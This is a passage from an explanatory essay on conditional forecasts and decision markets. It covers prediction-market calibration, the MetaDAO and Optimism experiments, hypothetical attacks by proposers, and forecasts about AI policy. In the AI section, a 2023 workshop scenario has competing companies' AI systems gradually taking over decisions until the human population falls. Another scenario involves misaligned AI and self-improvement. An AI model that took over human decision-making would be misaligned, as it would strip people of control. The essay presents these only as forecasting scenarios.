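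Kamala Harris had a 42% chance of the nomination and a 15% chance of the presidency on Polymarket in July 2024, according to CoinDesk's *Biden Overtakes VP Harris as Likeliest Dem Nominee on Polymarket*. Those odds imply a 36% chance of winning the presidency if she became the nominee. Scott Alexander reported in *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden* that replacing Joe Biden with Harris would make little difference, while replacing him with Gavin Newsom would raise the party's chances by 10 to 15 points.

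| Prices from | Forecast that met a result | Result | Forecast that never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | Dole loses by 5.2 points | Lost by 9.2 | Other Republicans win by 0.9 on average |
| January 2004 | Kerry gets 50.1% | Got 48.8% | Edwards gets 55.4% |
| April 2008 | Obama has a 57% chance | Won | Clinton has a 76% chance |
| September 2015 | Clinton has a 57–58% chance | Lost | Chances of the Democrats she defeated |
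| July 2024 | Harris has a 36% chance | Lost | Newsom does 10–15 points better than Biden |

If the three probabilities that can be checked against election results were right, we would expect the candidates to have won about 1.5 of those elections. They won one, which is about as close as three elections could come, but one win would also be unsurprising if the probabilities were quite wrong.

### Does 70% mean 70%?

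With enough questions, we can check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecasting site Metaculus has had conditional questions since 2023. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in value. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true.

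Metaculus also ran a tournament, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), with about 60 conditional questions over 14 months, which is too few for a good test. Even if every scored forecast had been 70%, luck alone would typically have shifted the share of events that happened by about six points.

No published study appears to measure how well calibrated conditional questions are on Metaculus, Manifold or the large exchanges. Existing studies cover prediction markets in general. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, found that early prices on Manifold were about eight points too high on average. It left out voided markets and did not report separately on conditional markets that paid out. Its author accepted a reader's objection that the analysis had selected markets using information that wasn't available when traders set the prices.

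*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on political questions on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that in sports betting, the prices of ordinary contracts behaved like probabilities for much of the contracts' life, but the prices of parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, did not. Conditional probabilities calculated from the price of a joint contract may therefore be unreliable, although people may bet on sports parlays for different reasons than on elections.

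Even a study that found good calibration would be little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for policies nobody tried. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 proposed reforms. For each, she gives a 40% chance that unemployment will fall if the government does nothing, and a 70% chance if it adopts the reform. In fact, the reforms have no effect, so the chance is 40% either way. The government adopts five of the reforms.

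Of her 95 scored forecasts for doing nothing, about 38 come true, as she expected. Of her five scored forecasts for reforms, about two come true, when she expected three or four. But two or fewer would come true about one time in six even if 70% were the right forecast. Her average Brier score is about 0.245, close to the 0.240 of someone who knew the true probabilities, even though she is wrong by 30 points about every reform.

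Checking the reform forecasts separately would eventually reveal the forecaster's errors. But if only five in every hundred proposals are adopted, it would take 1,000 proposals to get 50 results. Those results would also come only from reforms that a government chose to adopt, perhaps because they were unusually well prepared. A forecaster could be right to give those reforms a 70% chance and still be far too optimistic about what the rejected ones would have done.

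### Bets that will probably be void

Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of adopting a policy, and a conditional contract that pays $1 if the policy succeeds costs 50 cents. A trader who knows the true chance of success is 60% buys 200 contracts for $100. If the government adopts the policy, she expects to receive $120, a gain of $20. But adoption has only a 5% chance, so her expected gain is $1. If the bet ties up her money for a year, she also gives up the $4 she could have earned elsewhere at 4% interest.

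At 4% interest, a 50-cent price can be wrong by this much before it is worth correcting:

| Chance that the condition is met | True chances of success at which nobody gains by correcting the price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48% to 52% |
| 50% | 46% to 54% |
| 25% | 42% to 58% |
| 5% | 10% to 90% |

These figures leave out fees and the trader's dislike of risk, both of which would widen the ranges. If a quick decision meant that the trader got her refund after a month whenever the government rejected the policy, the range for a 5% condition would shrink to about 45% to 55%.

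Prices in conditional markets can be easy to move. In 2024, Manifold users could bet on whether Harris would win the election if she chose a given running mate. *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, a LessWrong post, describes how its writer spent 140 units of play money, worth at most 20 cents, to raise Gretchen Whitmer's price from 38% to 44%. The site would refund all but about three units if Harris chose someone else. Manifold's politics newsletter then devoted four paragraphs to Whitmer and cited the market as evidence that she was a reasonable choice. Its author later agreed with the criticism, but thought conditional markets could still be useful when the condition had more than a 25% chance and confounding was not too severe.

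Manipulating an ordinary market is harder because other traders can profit by correcting the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe large sales in October 2004 that pushed the price of a contract on Bush's re-election from 53 to 10, but the effect disappeared within a day. In contrast, anyone who corrected Whitmer's price would probably have received only a refund, minus a fee.

Joint contracts, like those in Iowa, avoid refunds but may still make unlikely choices look better than they should, because betting against such a choice ties up more money than betting on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a contract that pays $1 if Harris wins with Mark Kelly as her running mate. If it costs 4 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 2, she has to put up 96 cents for several months to bet against it, for an expected gain of 2 cents. Someone who thinks it is worth 6 cents can buy it for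 4 and expect a 50% return. A contract on Harris losing with Kelly would help, because the skeptical trader could buy that cheaply instead.

Another commenter suggests letting traders bet the same money on every possible running mate, since only one of those bets can count. As with pooling 1,000 markets, a trader would need to know something about many of the possible running mates to get the full benefit.

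A sponsor can also pay to keep a market active. *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008) describes contracts on government debt and the number of American troops in Iraq, conditional on which party won the presidency. Peter McCluskey funded an automated trader for these and related contracts, risking almost $50,000 on six markets. People traded them fairly often, and the prices implied higher debt and more troops if the Democrats lost. Intrade also offered unsubsidized contracts on growth, unemployment and crime under each candidate, but nobody had traded any of them. Because Obama won, only the forecasts for a Democratic president could be checked against what happened.

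Larger exchanges haven't made policy questions easy to trade. Kalshi and Polymarket have handled nearly $100 billion, but *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* found that trading in contracts on financial and economic events was patchy and that individual trades could move prices a lot. *Prediction Markets' Next Frontier*, from the digital-asset company Galaxy, describes a proposed alternative called an impact market, where someone could offer to buy bitcoin at $110,000 on the condition that the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates by 0.75 percentage points. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that such markets were still approaching launch.

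## How have decision markets performed when they made the choice?

The most careful trial of a decision market so far used the market's prices to choose which published experiments researchers would repeat. Crypto organizations have made most of the other decisions based on such markets, usually about their own money, and the quality of those decisions is much harder to judge.

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

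In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues started with 41 social science experiments that other researchers had run on Mechanical Turk and published in PNAS between 2015 and 2018. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether one central finding from each experiment would replicate. A finding counted as replicated if a new experiment, usually much larger, found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

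The researchers announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17, drawn at random. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the researchers used inverse-probability weighting and multiplied participants' real-money payoffs on the two selected by 8.5.

| Final price | Experiments repeated | Findings that replicated |
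|---|---|---|
| 12 highest | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| 12 lowest | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| The 17 in between | 2 | 0 |

The correlation between price and result was 0.505, with a P value of 0.008. Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because they had planned to reserve stronger language for P values below 0.005. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.71, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

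The market added little to what the researchers had learned from a survey before trading began, in which the participants gave their own probabilities. The average survey answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the market prices and 0.48 with the results. The market's Brier score was 0.188 and the survey's was 0.202, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

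The ranking also depends on the measure of success. When replication is defined as the new effect being statistically compatible with the original one, 6 of the 12 highest-priced findings replicated and 9 of the 12 lowest-priced ones did. This doesn't count against the traders' forecasts, because they had bet on statistical significance. But an organization that uses decision markets to choose policies also has to choose a measure of success, and its choice could reverse the market's ranking in the same way.

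The trial shows that people can trade sensibly under the payment rule that theory requires, but it doesn't show that the rule made them trade honestly, because no comparison group traded under a different rule. It was also an easy case. Repeating an experiment doesn't affect whether its finding is true, so the trial can't test whether traders can predict the effects of a choice. The researchers also lost little by randomly choosing two experiments to repeat.

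In principle, the random draw also makes it possible to estimate how many of the 41 findings would replicate, including the 15 that nobody retested. Each of the two drawn experiments represents 8.5 of the 17 in the middle. Neither replicated, which gives an estimate of 14 out of 41, or 34%. The estimate would have been 55% if one had replicated and 76% if both had. The average market price was 58%. Drawing two experiments at random is enough to give traders a reason to be honest, but two results are far too few to check their forecasts for the experiments left out.

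### Governing by the price of a token

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, and its token holders usually vote on what it does. MetaDAO, which began on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, replaced the votes with markets and now also runs such markets for other organizations. It measures success by the price of each organization's own token.

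Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024), an audit of MetaDAO's software, explains the procedure. When somebody proposes an action, such as paying a developer, the software opens one market for the case where the proposal passes and another for the case where it fails. A trader can split any token or digital dollar into a "pass" version and a "fail" version. When trading ends, the versions that match the decision turn back into ordinary tokens and dollars, and the others become worthless.

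Suppose a token trades at $5.00 and its pass version at $5.10. A holder who thinks the proposal would reduce the token's value to $4.80 can split her token into pass and fail versions and sell the pass version for 5.10 pass dollars. If the proposal passes, she has $5.10 instead of a token she values at $4.80. If it fails, her bet is in effect refunded, because her fail version becomes an ordinary token again.

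The proposal passes if the average pass price over the trading period exceeds the average fail price by a set margin. Averaging makes last-minute price manipulation much less effective. In a market that lasts three days, raising the price by 10% for the final hour raises the average by only 0.14%. Neodyme noticed that the software kept updating the average after the deadline until somebody settled the proposal, so a late price change could still reverse the result. MetaDAO accepted that risk at the time.

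MetaDAO doesn't choose at random or weight its payoffs, so traders still have the incentive Othman and Sandholm found to misreport. A large token holder has some reason to resist it, but a trader who owns no tokens doesn't. If a lie gets a proposal approved that lowers the token's value by 2%, someone with $1 million in tokens loses $20,000.

When the token price is the measure, traders don't have to wait years for a result. But the price reflects what investors believe about the organization's future, so a market can settle without anyone finding out whether the proposal did what its supporters promised.

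### MetaDAO's record

According to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, nine organizations had put 62 proposals through MetaDAO's markets by about March 2025. Trading since May 2024 came to $2.26 million. Proposals averaged 246 trades of about $219 each, or roughly $54,000 per proposal, so a fairly small group of people could have moved many of these prices.

Trading volume is uneven. Pineanalytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* gives totals of $205,000 for the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million for the fourth. One disputed proposal accounted for about a quarter of the $3.6 million. In October 2026, Galaxy reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 organizations, an average of $2.3 million each. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* valued MetaDAO's own treasury at about $1.25 million in July 2026, so if both figures are right, nearly all of the $50.5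 million belongs to other organizations.

Several of the people and firms who describe this record have a stake in it. Galaxy is an investment firm, and MetaDAO's disclosure to Blockworks lists it as a paid market maker for MetaDAO's token, with a loan of up to 600,000 tokens, about 2.6% of the supply. The same filing shows that Hanson advises MetaDAO in return for 0.1% of its tokens. These interests are no reason to reject Galaxy's count of $50.5 million under the markets' control, but that figure doesn't measure how well the markets have used the money.

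MetaDAO's supporters often mention an early attempt at manipulation that failed. The trader Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens from MetaDAO below the market price. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, one of the founders says that Hawkins spent $250,000 to move the markets in his favor, much of it on pass tokens, and that other traders defeated him. Traders did oppose the manipulation, but Hawkins may have lost little, because the software would have returned whatever he had spent on pass tokens when the proposal failed.

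The market's rejection of a deal in October 2025 is the best-documented case of a decision that looks right in hindsight. Two investment firms, DBA and Variant, had offered $6 million for about 1.47 million new tokens at $4.08 each. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, this was 30% to 40% below the market price, and the new tokens would have diluted existing holders by 7% to 8%. Selling 7.5% of the enlarged supply at a 35% discount costs existing holders about 2.6% of their value. To be worthwhile for them, the deal had to bring other benefits worth more than that, and traders evidently didn't think it would. DBA's co-founder later agreed that the discount was too large.

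Later that month, the market approved a more flexible plan to sell up to 2 million tokens, which raised $10 million. MetaDAO's filing lists about 1.3 million tokens sold directly to investors after it split its tokens in 2025, which implies an average price of at least $7.70. Variant invested $2.5 million on the new terms. So MetaDAO raised more money from fewer tokens, although a rising token price may explain much of the improvement. The problem with the first offer was also easy to see, so an ordinary vote might have rejected it too.

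Two decisions in which a market ended a project are harder to judge. On March 3, 2026, holders of a token issued by Ranger Finance proposed to liquidate the company's treasury, accusing it of misrepresenting its 2025 revenue to attract investors. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading, and that $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pools. Supporters thought the market had protected investors from a bad company, while critics thought uninformed traders had made a poor decision.

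Ranger later closed. Its head named the liquidation as a major cause, along with a theft from Drift, another crypto project, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026). A company that loses its treasury is likely to fail even if it was sound, so the closure doesn't show that the traders were right. Whether the decision was a mistake depends on how Ranger would have done had it kept its treasury, which can no longer be observed.

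In the other case, a group proposed to buy out the holders of a token called ZKFG for 15 cents per token, and the market approved. The group already owned a large majority of the tokens, which Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private* says made opposing the group unappealing. The price may have been fair, but the market's approval is weak evidence of that because the buyers held most of the tokens.

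### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, an organization that governs a group of blockchains, tried to compare a decision market with a committee. In March 2025, a market and Optimism's Grants Council each ranked the same list of 22 projects, and the top five on each list were to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would rise in 84 days if it received a grant. (Deposits here means the dollar value of the assets that users had placed in the project on Optimism's blockchains.)

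Forecasters used play money, and the best could win real tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 participants, after the removal of 4,122 suspected bots, and 5,898 trades. Nearly nine in ten participants were new to Optimism's governance. The projects near the top of either list were:

| Project | Market's rank | Forecast rise in deposits | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
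| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Silo | 6 | $41.2 million | 8 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The forecasts were far too high. The market forecast gains totaling about $239 million for its five winners, but a reader of Optimism's findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favorite, gained nothing. Optimism thinks people confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of Rocket Pool's token in other projects, which didn't count.

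The prizes may have encouraged wild forecasts. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) says that 75% of a forecaster's result depended on her percentage profit. Someone with 50 play tokens could bet them all on a 10% chance of multiplying them tenfold. On average she would gain nothing, but she would have a 10% chance of finishing near the top, and she would lose no real money if the bet failed. Optimism also suspects that participating projects raised their own forecasts to win grants, and that the opening figure of 50 million play tokens influenced the estimates.

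The market's choices looked better than its forecasts. Deposits in its five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. According to Optimism, the market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list. If those two were the best of all 22, five random picks would include both only about 4% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some useful knowledge.

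But most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a representative of the council objects that this project's deposits fell when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, and that most of the dollar gain came from rising prices. The council also complained that it had to rank the projects without seeing how they would use the money, although judging such plans is its main skill. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process, but because the council ranked the projects without those plans, the contest didn't compare the market with the council at its best.

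The larger problem is that forecasters predicted growth with a grant, when Optimism needed to know how much growth a grant would add. Suppose one project would gain $40 million with a grant and $39 million without, and another would gain $10 million with a grant and $2 million without. The market would select the first project over the second, even though a grant would add $1 million to the first and $8 million to the second. Forecasting growth both with and without a grant would have required two markets for each project.

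Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, compares projects just above and just below the cutoff, where the forecasts were almost identical. At first the grants appeared to increase deposits. Once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but it does suggest that the market mainly picked projects that were already growing. If so, ranking projects by past growth might have worked about as well.

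### How a proposer can cheat

A market that accepts proposals from anyone must also deal with people who write proposals to enrich themselves. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to get a bad proposal approved in a market like MetaDAO's. In its examples, a proposal passes if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price. In four of the attacks, as with the lies that Othman and Sandholm studied, a proposer whose proposal fails gets back what he spent on pass tokens and loses little more than the cost of submitting the proposal.

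The simplest attack is theft, where someone asks for $1 million for consulting work nobody needs. If the proposal passes, a token now worth $1.00 will be worth 98 cents. He keeps the pass price at $1.02 by buying every pass token others offer, and loses 4 cents on each. Opponents would have to sell him 25 million tokens before his losses matched the $1 million.

That may be a large part of all the tokens there are. Let *t* be the stolen share of the organization's value and *h* the margin that a proposal needs. The thief loses *h* + *t* on each token he buys, as a share of its price, so opponents can make the theft unprofitable only by selling him this share of all tokens:

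*t* / (*h* + *t*)

If both are 2%, the share is one half. Raising the margin to 10% would reduce the share to one sixth, but the organization would then reject every honest proposal that adds less than 10% to its value.

Many holders won't sell even when they dislike the proposal, because selling pass tokens means giving up their investment if it passes. Someone who thinks a token is worth $1.10 and expects the theft to cost her 2% still values it at about $1.08, so she won't sell for $1.02. Letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal would help, but they would need a lot of money and would have to be confident that the proposal has no hidden merits.

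A proposer can also promise useful work and do it only if skipping it would cost him more. Suppose he asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost him $180,000 to deliver. If he doesn't deliver, he loses 3 cents on each pass token he bought to support the price. If opponents sell him 4 million tokens, he would lose $120,000 by not delivering, which is less than the work would cost, so he doesn't deliver. If they sell him 10 million, he would lose $300,000, so he delivers and the tokens are worth what he paid. Contracts that make payment depend on delivery would prevent this if somebody checks the terms before trading starts.

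Another attack exploits the bias that made the worse coin more expensive on Manifold. A proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign while it is still unknown whether a major exchange will take part. There is a 20% chance that it will, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million. Otherwise the campaign will be worth $100,000. On average the organization would lose $280,000, but traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the exchange joins, so they price the pass token as if it probably will. If the news always came early enough for prices to adjust, the market would approve the campaign only when the exchange was taking part, which is what holders want. But high prices from before the news could keep the average price above the approval threshold even after bad news arrives.

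The attack based on vagueness is less convincing as the post presents it. In the post's example, a proposer keeps the details of a $750,000 deal confidential, and a skeptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad and a 40% chance that it is secretly very good. She would gain $26,000 by selling a million pass tokens if it is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good, so she expects to lose $8,400 and doesn't sell. But given those beliefs, a pass token is worth about $1.028 on average, more than the $1.02 needed for approval. She doesn't sell because she thinks the deal is worth approving, not because she is too frightened to correct a wrong price. The proposer misled her by keeping the details secret, and could mislead a committee the same way.

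The last attack is extortion. A company that supplies an important service asks for $500,000 for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw the service if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to 96.5 cents. The proposal then needs a pass price of only 98.4 cents, and it passes because traders value the pass token at 99 cents. The prices are correct, since paying is better than suffering the threatened damage. A board could discourage such demands by announcing that it never pays them, but an organization that always follows the higher price can't make that promise.

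The post concludes that reviewers have to screen proposals before trading and punish abusive ones. This brings back the problem that futarchy was supposed to solve, because reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block their rivals' proposals. The post also suggests random choice to prevent the attack that exploits uncertainty, but in an open system people could then submit proposals in the hope of random approval. Someone who asked for $10 million and had a 0.1% chance of random approval would expect to gain $10,000. Random choice would therefore also need reviewers or high submission fees.

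One commenter on the post argues that the danger is more theoretical than practical. If a theft of 2% succeeded, holders would conclude that more thefts were likely and value the token at perhaps 5% to 10% less. The commenter says he reasoned this way when a developer asked an organization he knew for an overpaid job. By the formula above, that discount would reduce the share of tokens that opponents need to sell from one half to between 17% and 29%. The post's author answers that some holders would still refuse to sell, and that the larger discount mostly reflects what approval reveals about the organization rather than harm from the proposal itself. A market design that removed this kind of bias would also remove the protection.

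All five attacks are hypothetical, and whether they succeed depends on the numbers chosen. MetaDAO stated in its May 2026 filing that it knew of no exploit that had affected its token holders, but an overpriced contract that the market approved probably wouldn't count as one. The filing also shows that MetaDAO already has something like a gatekeeper, a small group of key holders, any three of whom can agree to cancel or remove a proposal. The company that directs this group also receives up to $240,000 a month from MetaDAO under a contract that the market approved. Nothing suggests that the group has abused its power, but token holders have to trust it not to, and the post says such a system can't avoid that kind of trust. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually, which would end the risk of abuse but also remove a defense against attacks by proposers.

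### How long a record would it take?

More decisions like these won't automatically show whether the markets choose well. When a proposal passes, pass tokens become ordinary tokens, so the final pass price will nearly always be close to the token's market price a moment later. That match follows from how the tokens work and isn't evidence of an accurate forecast. Nobody finds out whether the fail price was right. Comparing approved proposals with rejected ones doesn't help either, because traders approved the ones that looked better.

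The fairest comparison is between proposals that barely passed and proposals that barely failed, but it requires many of each. Suppose such a decision typically changes a token's value by 3%, while other news typically moves the price by 30% over the following month. Researchers would then need about 800 narrow approvals and 800 narrow rejections to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. MetaDAO's markets decided 62 proposals of all kinds in roughly their first 16 months. If researchers looked only at the first day, when other news might move the price by 5%, they would need about 22 of each. But the first day's price shows only what investors think of the decision, which the market had already measured.

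A grant program could learn faster by measuring something other than its token price and choosing at random between projects with nearly equal forecasts. In Optimism's market, the forecasts for Polynomial and Silo, the projects on either side of the cutoff, were within a tenth of a percent of each other. Based on those forecasts, awarding the last grant at random between them would have made almost no difference to the expected outcome. Over many rounds, similar draws would show how much a grant improves the outcome for projects near the cutoff.

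## What conditional forecasts about AI policy have been made so far?

Researchers have collected conditional forecasts about AI since at least 2023. Most of these forecasts assume that AI develops at a certain speed, and only a few assume that somebody adopts a certain policy. A forecast of cybercrime if AI advances quickly can help a government prepare, but a government can't choose how hard the technology is to develop. To decide whether to pass a law, it needs forecasts of the same outcome with and without the law.

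### A workshop on four futures

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. They wanted to find the policies that would do most to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part. Metaculus reports the median forecast for each question, which usually comes from only five or six people.

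The organizers began with four scenarios for 2030. In the first, society has stopped AI at about the level of GPT-5. In the second, an international organization controls the only superintelligent system. In the third, competing companies' systems gradually take over decisions until the human population starts to fall. In the fourth, a secret project leads to human extinction. The specialists named developments that might lead to each scenario, and the organizers turned these into questions. Metaculus reports no probability for any of the four scenarios, with or without a policy.

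The outcome being forecast was recursive self-improvement, in which a language model improves a program, such as Auto-GPT, that lets it act on its own. Participants were most hopeful about two measures. One would restrict APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a language model, so that a model couldn't call itself. The other, called an export control at the workshop, would forbid anyone in the United States from open-sourcing a language model above a certain power.

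| Policy by 2027 | Chance of adoption | Chance of self-improvement if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | 60% |

Without API restrictions, the forecast was 90%. Metaculus concludes that making either policy more likely could be valuable to anyone worried about self-improving programs. But the forecasts give little support to API restrictions by themselves. If the 67% covers every case with API restrictions, then five of its seven percentage points of probability are cases that also have export controls. The chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone must then be

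(7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) / 2 = 84.5%,

which is hardly better than 90%. If the chance of getting both policies were 4% instead of 5%, the answer would be 76%. Medians from a handful of people can't support such fine distinctions, and Metaculus itself warns against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

The gap also may not be causal. Participants gave the United States a 30% chance of limiting the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if not. By the same reasoning, a government that restricts APIs has probably had a scare, and may be taking other precautions too.

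With less than a month left before 2027, the United States appears to have adopted neither of the two favored policies, so only the 90% forecast can still be checked against an outcome. Another forecast shows that it can be hard to tell which policy condition was met. Participants saw a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anyone writing a conditional forecast about reporting rules would have needed to specify whether a policy that lasts only 15 months counts.

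### Safeguards against epidemics

A study of biological risk offers a cleaner comparison. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers under several assumptions:

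| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows compare the risk with and without a set of policies, assuming AI is equally dangerous in both cases. Under these policies, AI companies would protect their models against users who try to get round the safety rules, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these numbers, the policies would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Some of that reduction may come from other measures, if experts assumed that a government strict enough to require screening would also be better prepared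 for epidemics.

Any outcome in 2028 will be weak evidence about the accuracy of these forecasts. A risk of 1.25% a year means one epidemic every 80 years on average, and a risk of 0.4% means one every 250 years, so everybody expects a year without an epidemic.

One of the conditions has already been met. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030. If the experts' conditional forecast was a good guide, forecasters should then have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 30 superforecasters and 47 experts. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The later survey asked different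 people, so it doesn't necessarily show that anyone departed from their own earlier forecast. But the comparison gives a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts show what forecasters will believe once a condition is met.

The second survey also asked about a randomized trial, which let the researchers check forecasts for two conditions at once. Active Site, a nonprofit organization, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models. These are the shares who completed all three core tasks, with the median forecasts:

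| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. A single trial with mid-2025 models is weak evidence of what newer models can do. However, it shows that specialists can greatly misjudge AI's effect on a task they know well, and any estimate of the value of safeguards depends on that effect.

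After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would put the risk at 1.3% if a future trial found that half of the novices with language models succeeded. That is close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza, so the two panels seem to agree about how dangerous such a world would be.

### Six economic policies

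Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked more directly for causal effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated how each of six policies would change American economic growth and labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The researchers told respondents to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the conditions in which a government might adopt it. A forecaster who followed these instructions would not lower their estimate of a basic income's effects just because Congress is more likely to pass one when jobs are disappearing.

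These are economists' median forecasts of changes by 2030, in percentage points. Where there are two figures, one is conditional on rapid AI progress and the other is unconditional.

| Policy | Yearly growth | Labor force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +0.1 or +0.2 | +0.5 or +1 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 |
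| Federal spending on AI of 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.2 or +0.3 | 0 |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 or +2 |

A decision market that measured success by participation would presumably have chosen the job guarantee, but only 13.7% of the economists supported it. More generous unemployment insurance had 62.3% support, although the economists expected it to change neither outcome. They evidently cared about much that the two outcomes left out, such as cost and protection from hardship.

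Few of these forecasts will ever be checked against an outcome. The economists' median chance of adoption by the end of 2026 ranged from under 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee to 15% for the spending on AI. Even if a policy were adopted, we would see growth only with the policy, while each forecast is of the difference between growth with it and without it. The economists' combined forecast for growth, made without any assumption about AI, ran from about 0.7% at the 10th percentile to 4.6% at the 90th. With that much uncertainty, nobody could detect an effect of 0.1 percentage points from a single growth figure.

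The researchers paid members of the public a flat fee and other respondents by the hour, and gave prizes for the best written explanations. Nobody could earn more by forecasting accurately or by steering a decision toward the branch they understood best.

### Fast and slow progress

Most of the economic study's conditional forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on policies. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance on average, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues use this gap to estimate that rapid progress would lead to about 10 million fewer jobs. They add that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's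 effect.

They also checked whether each economist's forecasts were consistent, which can be done before the outcome is known. A forecaster's overall forecast must equal the average of her forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave an overall range too narrow to fit with their own forecast for rapid progress. At least one number in each of those inconsistent sets must be wrong, though consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate.

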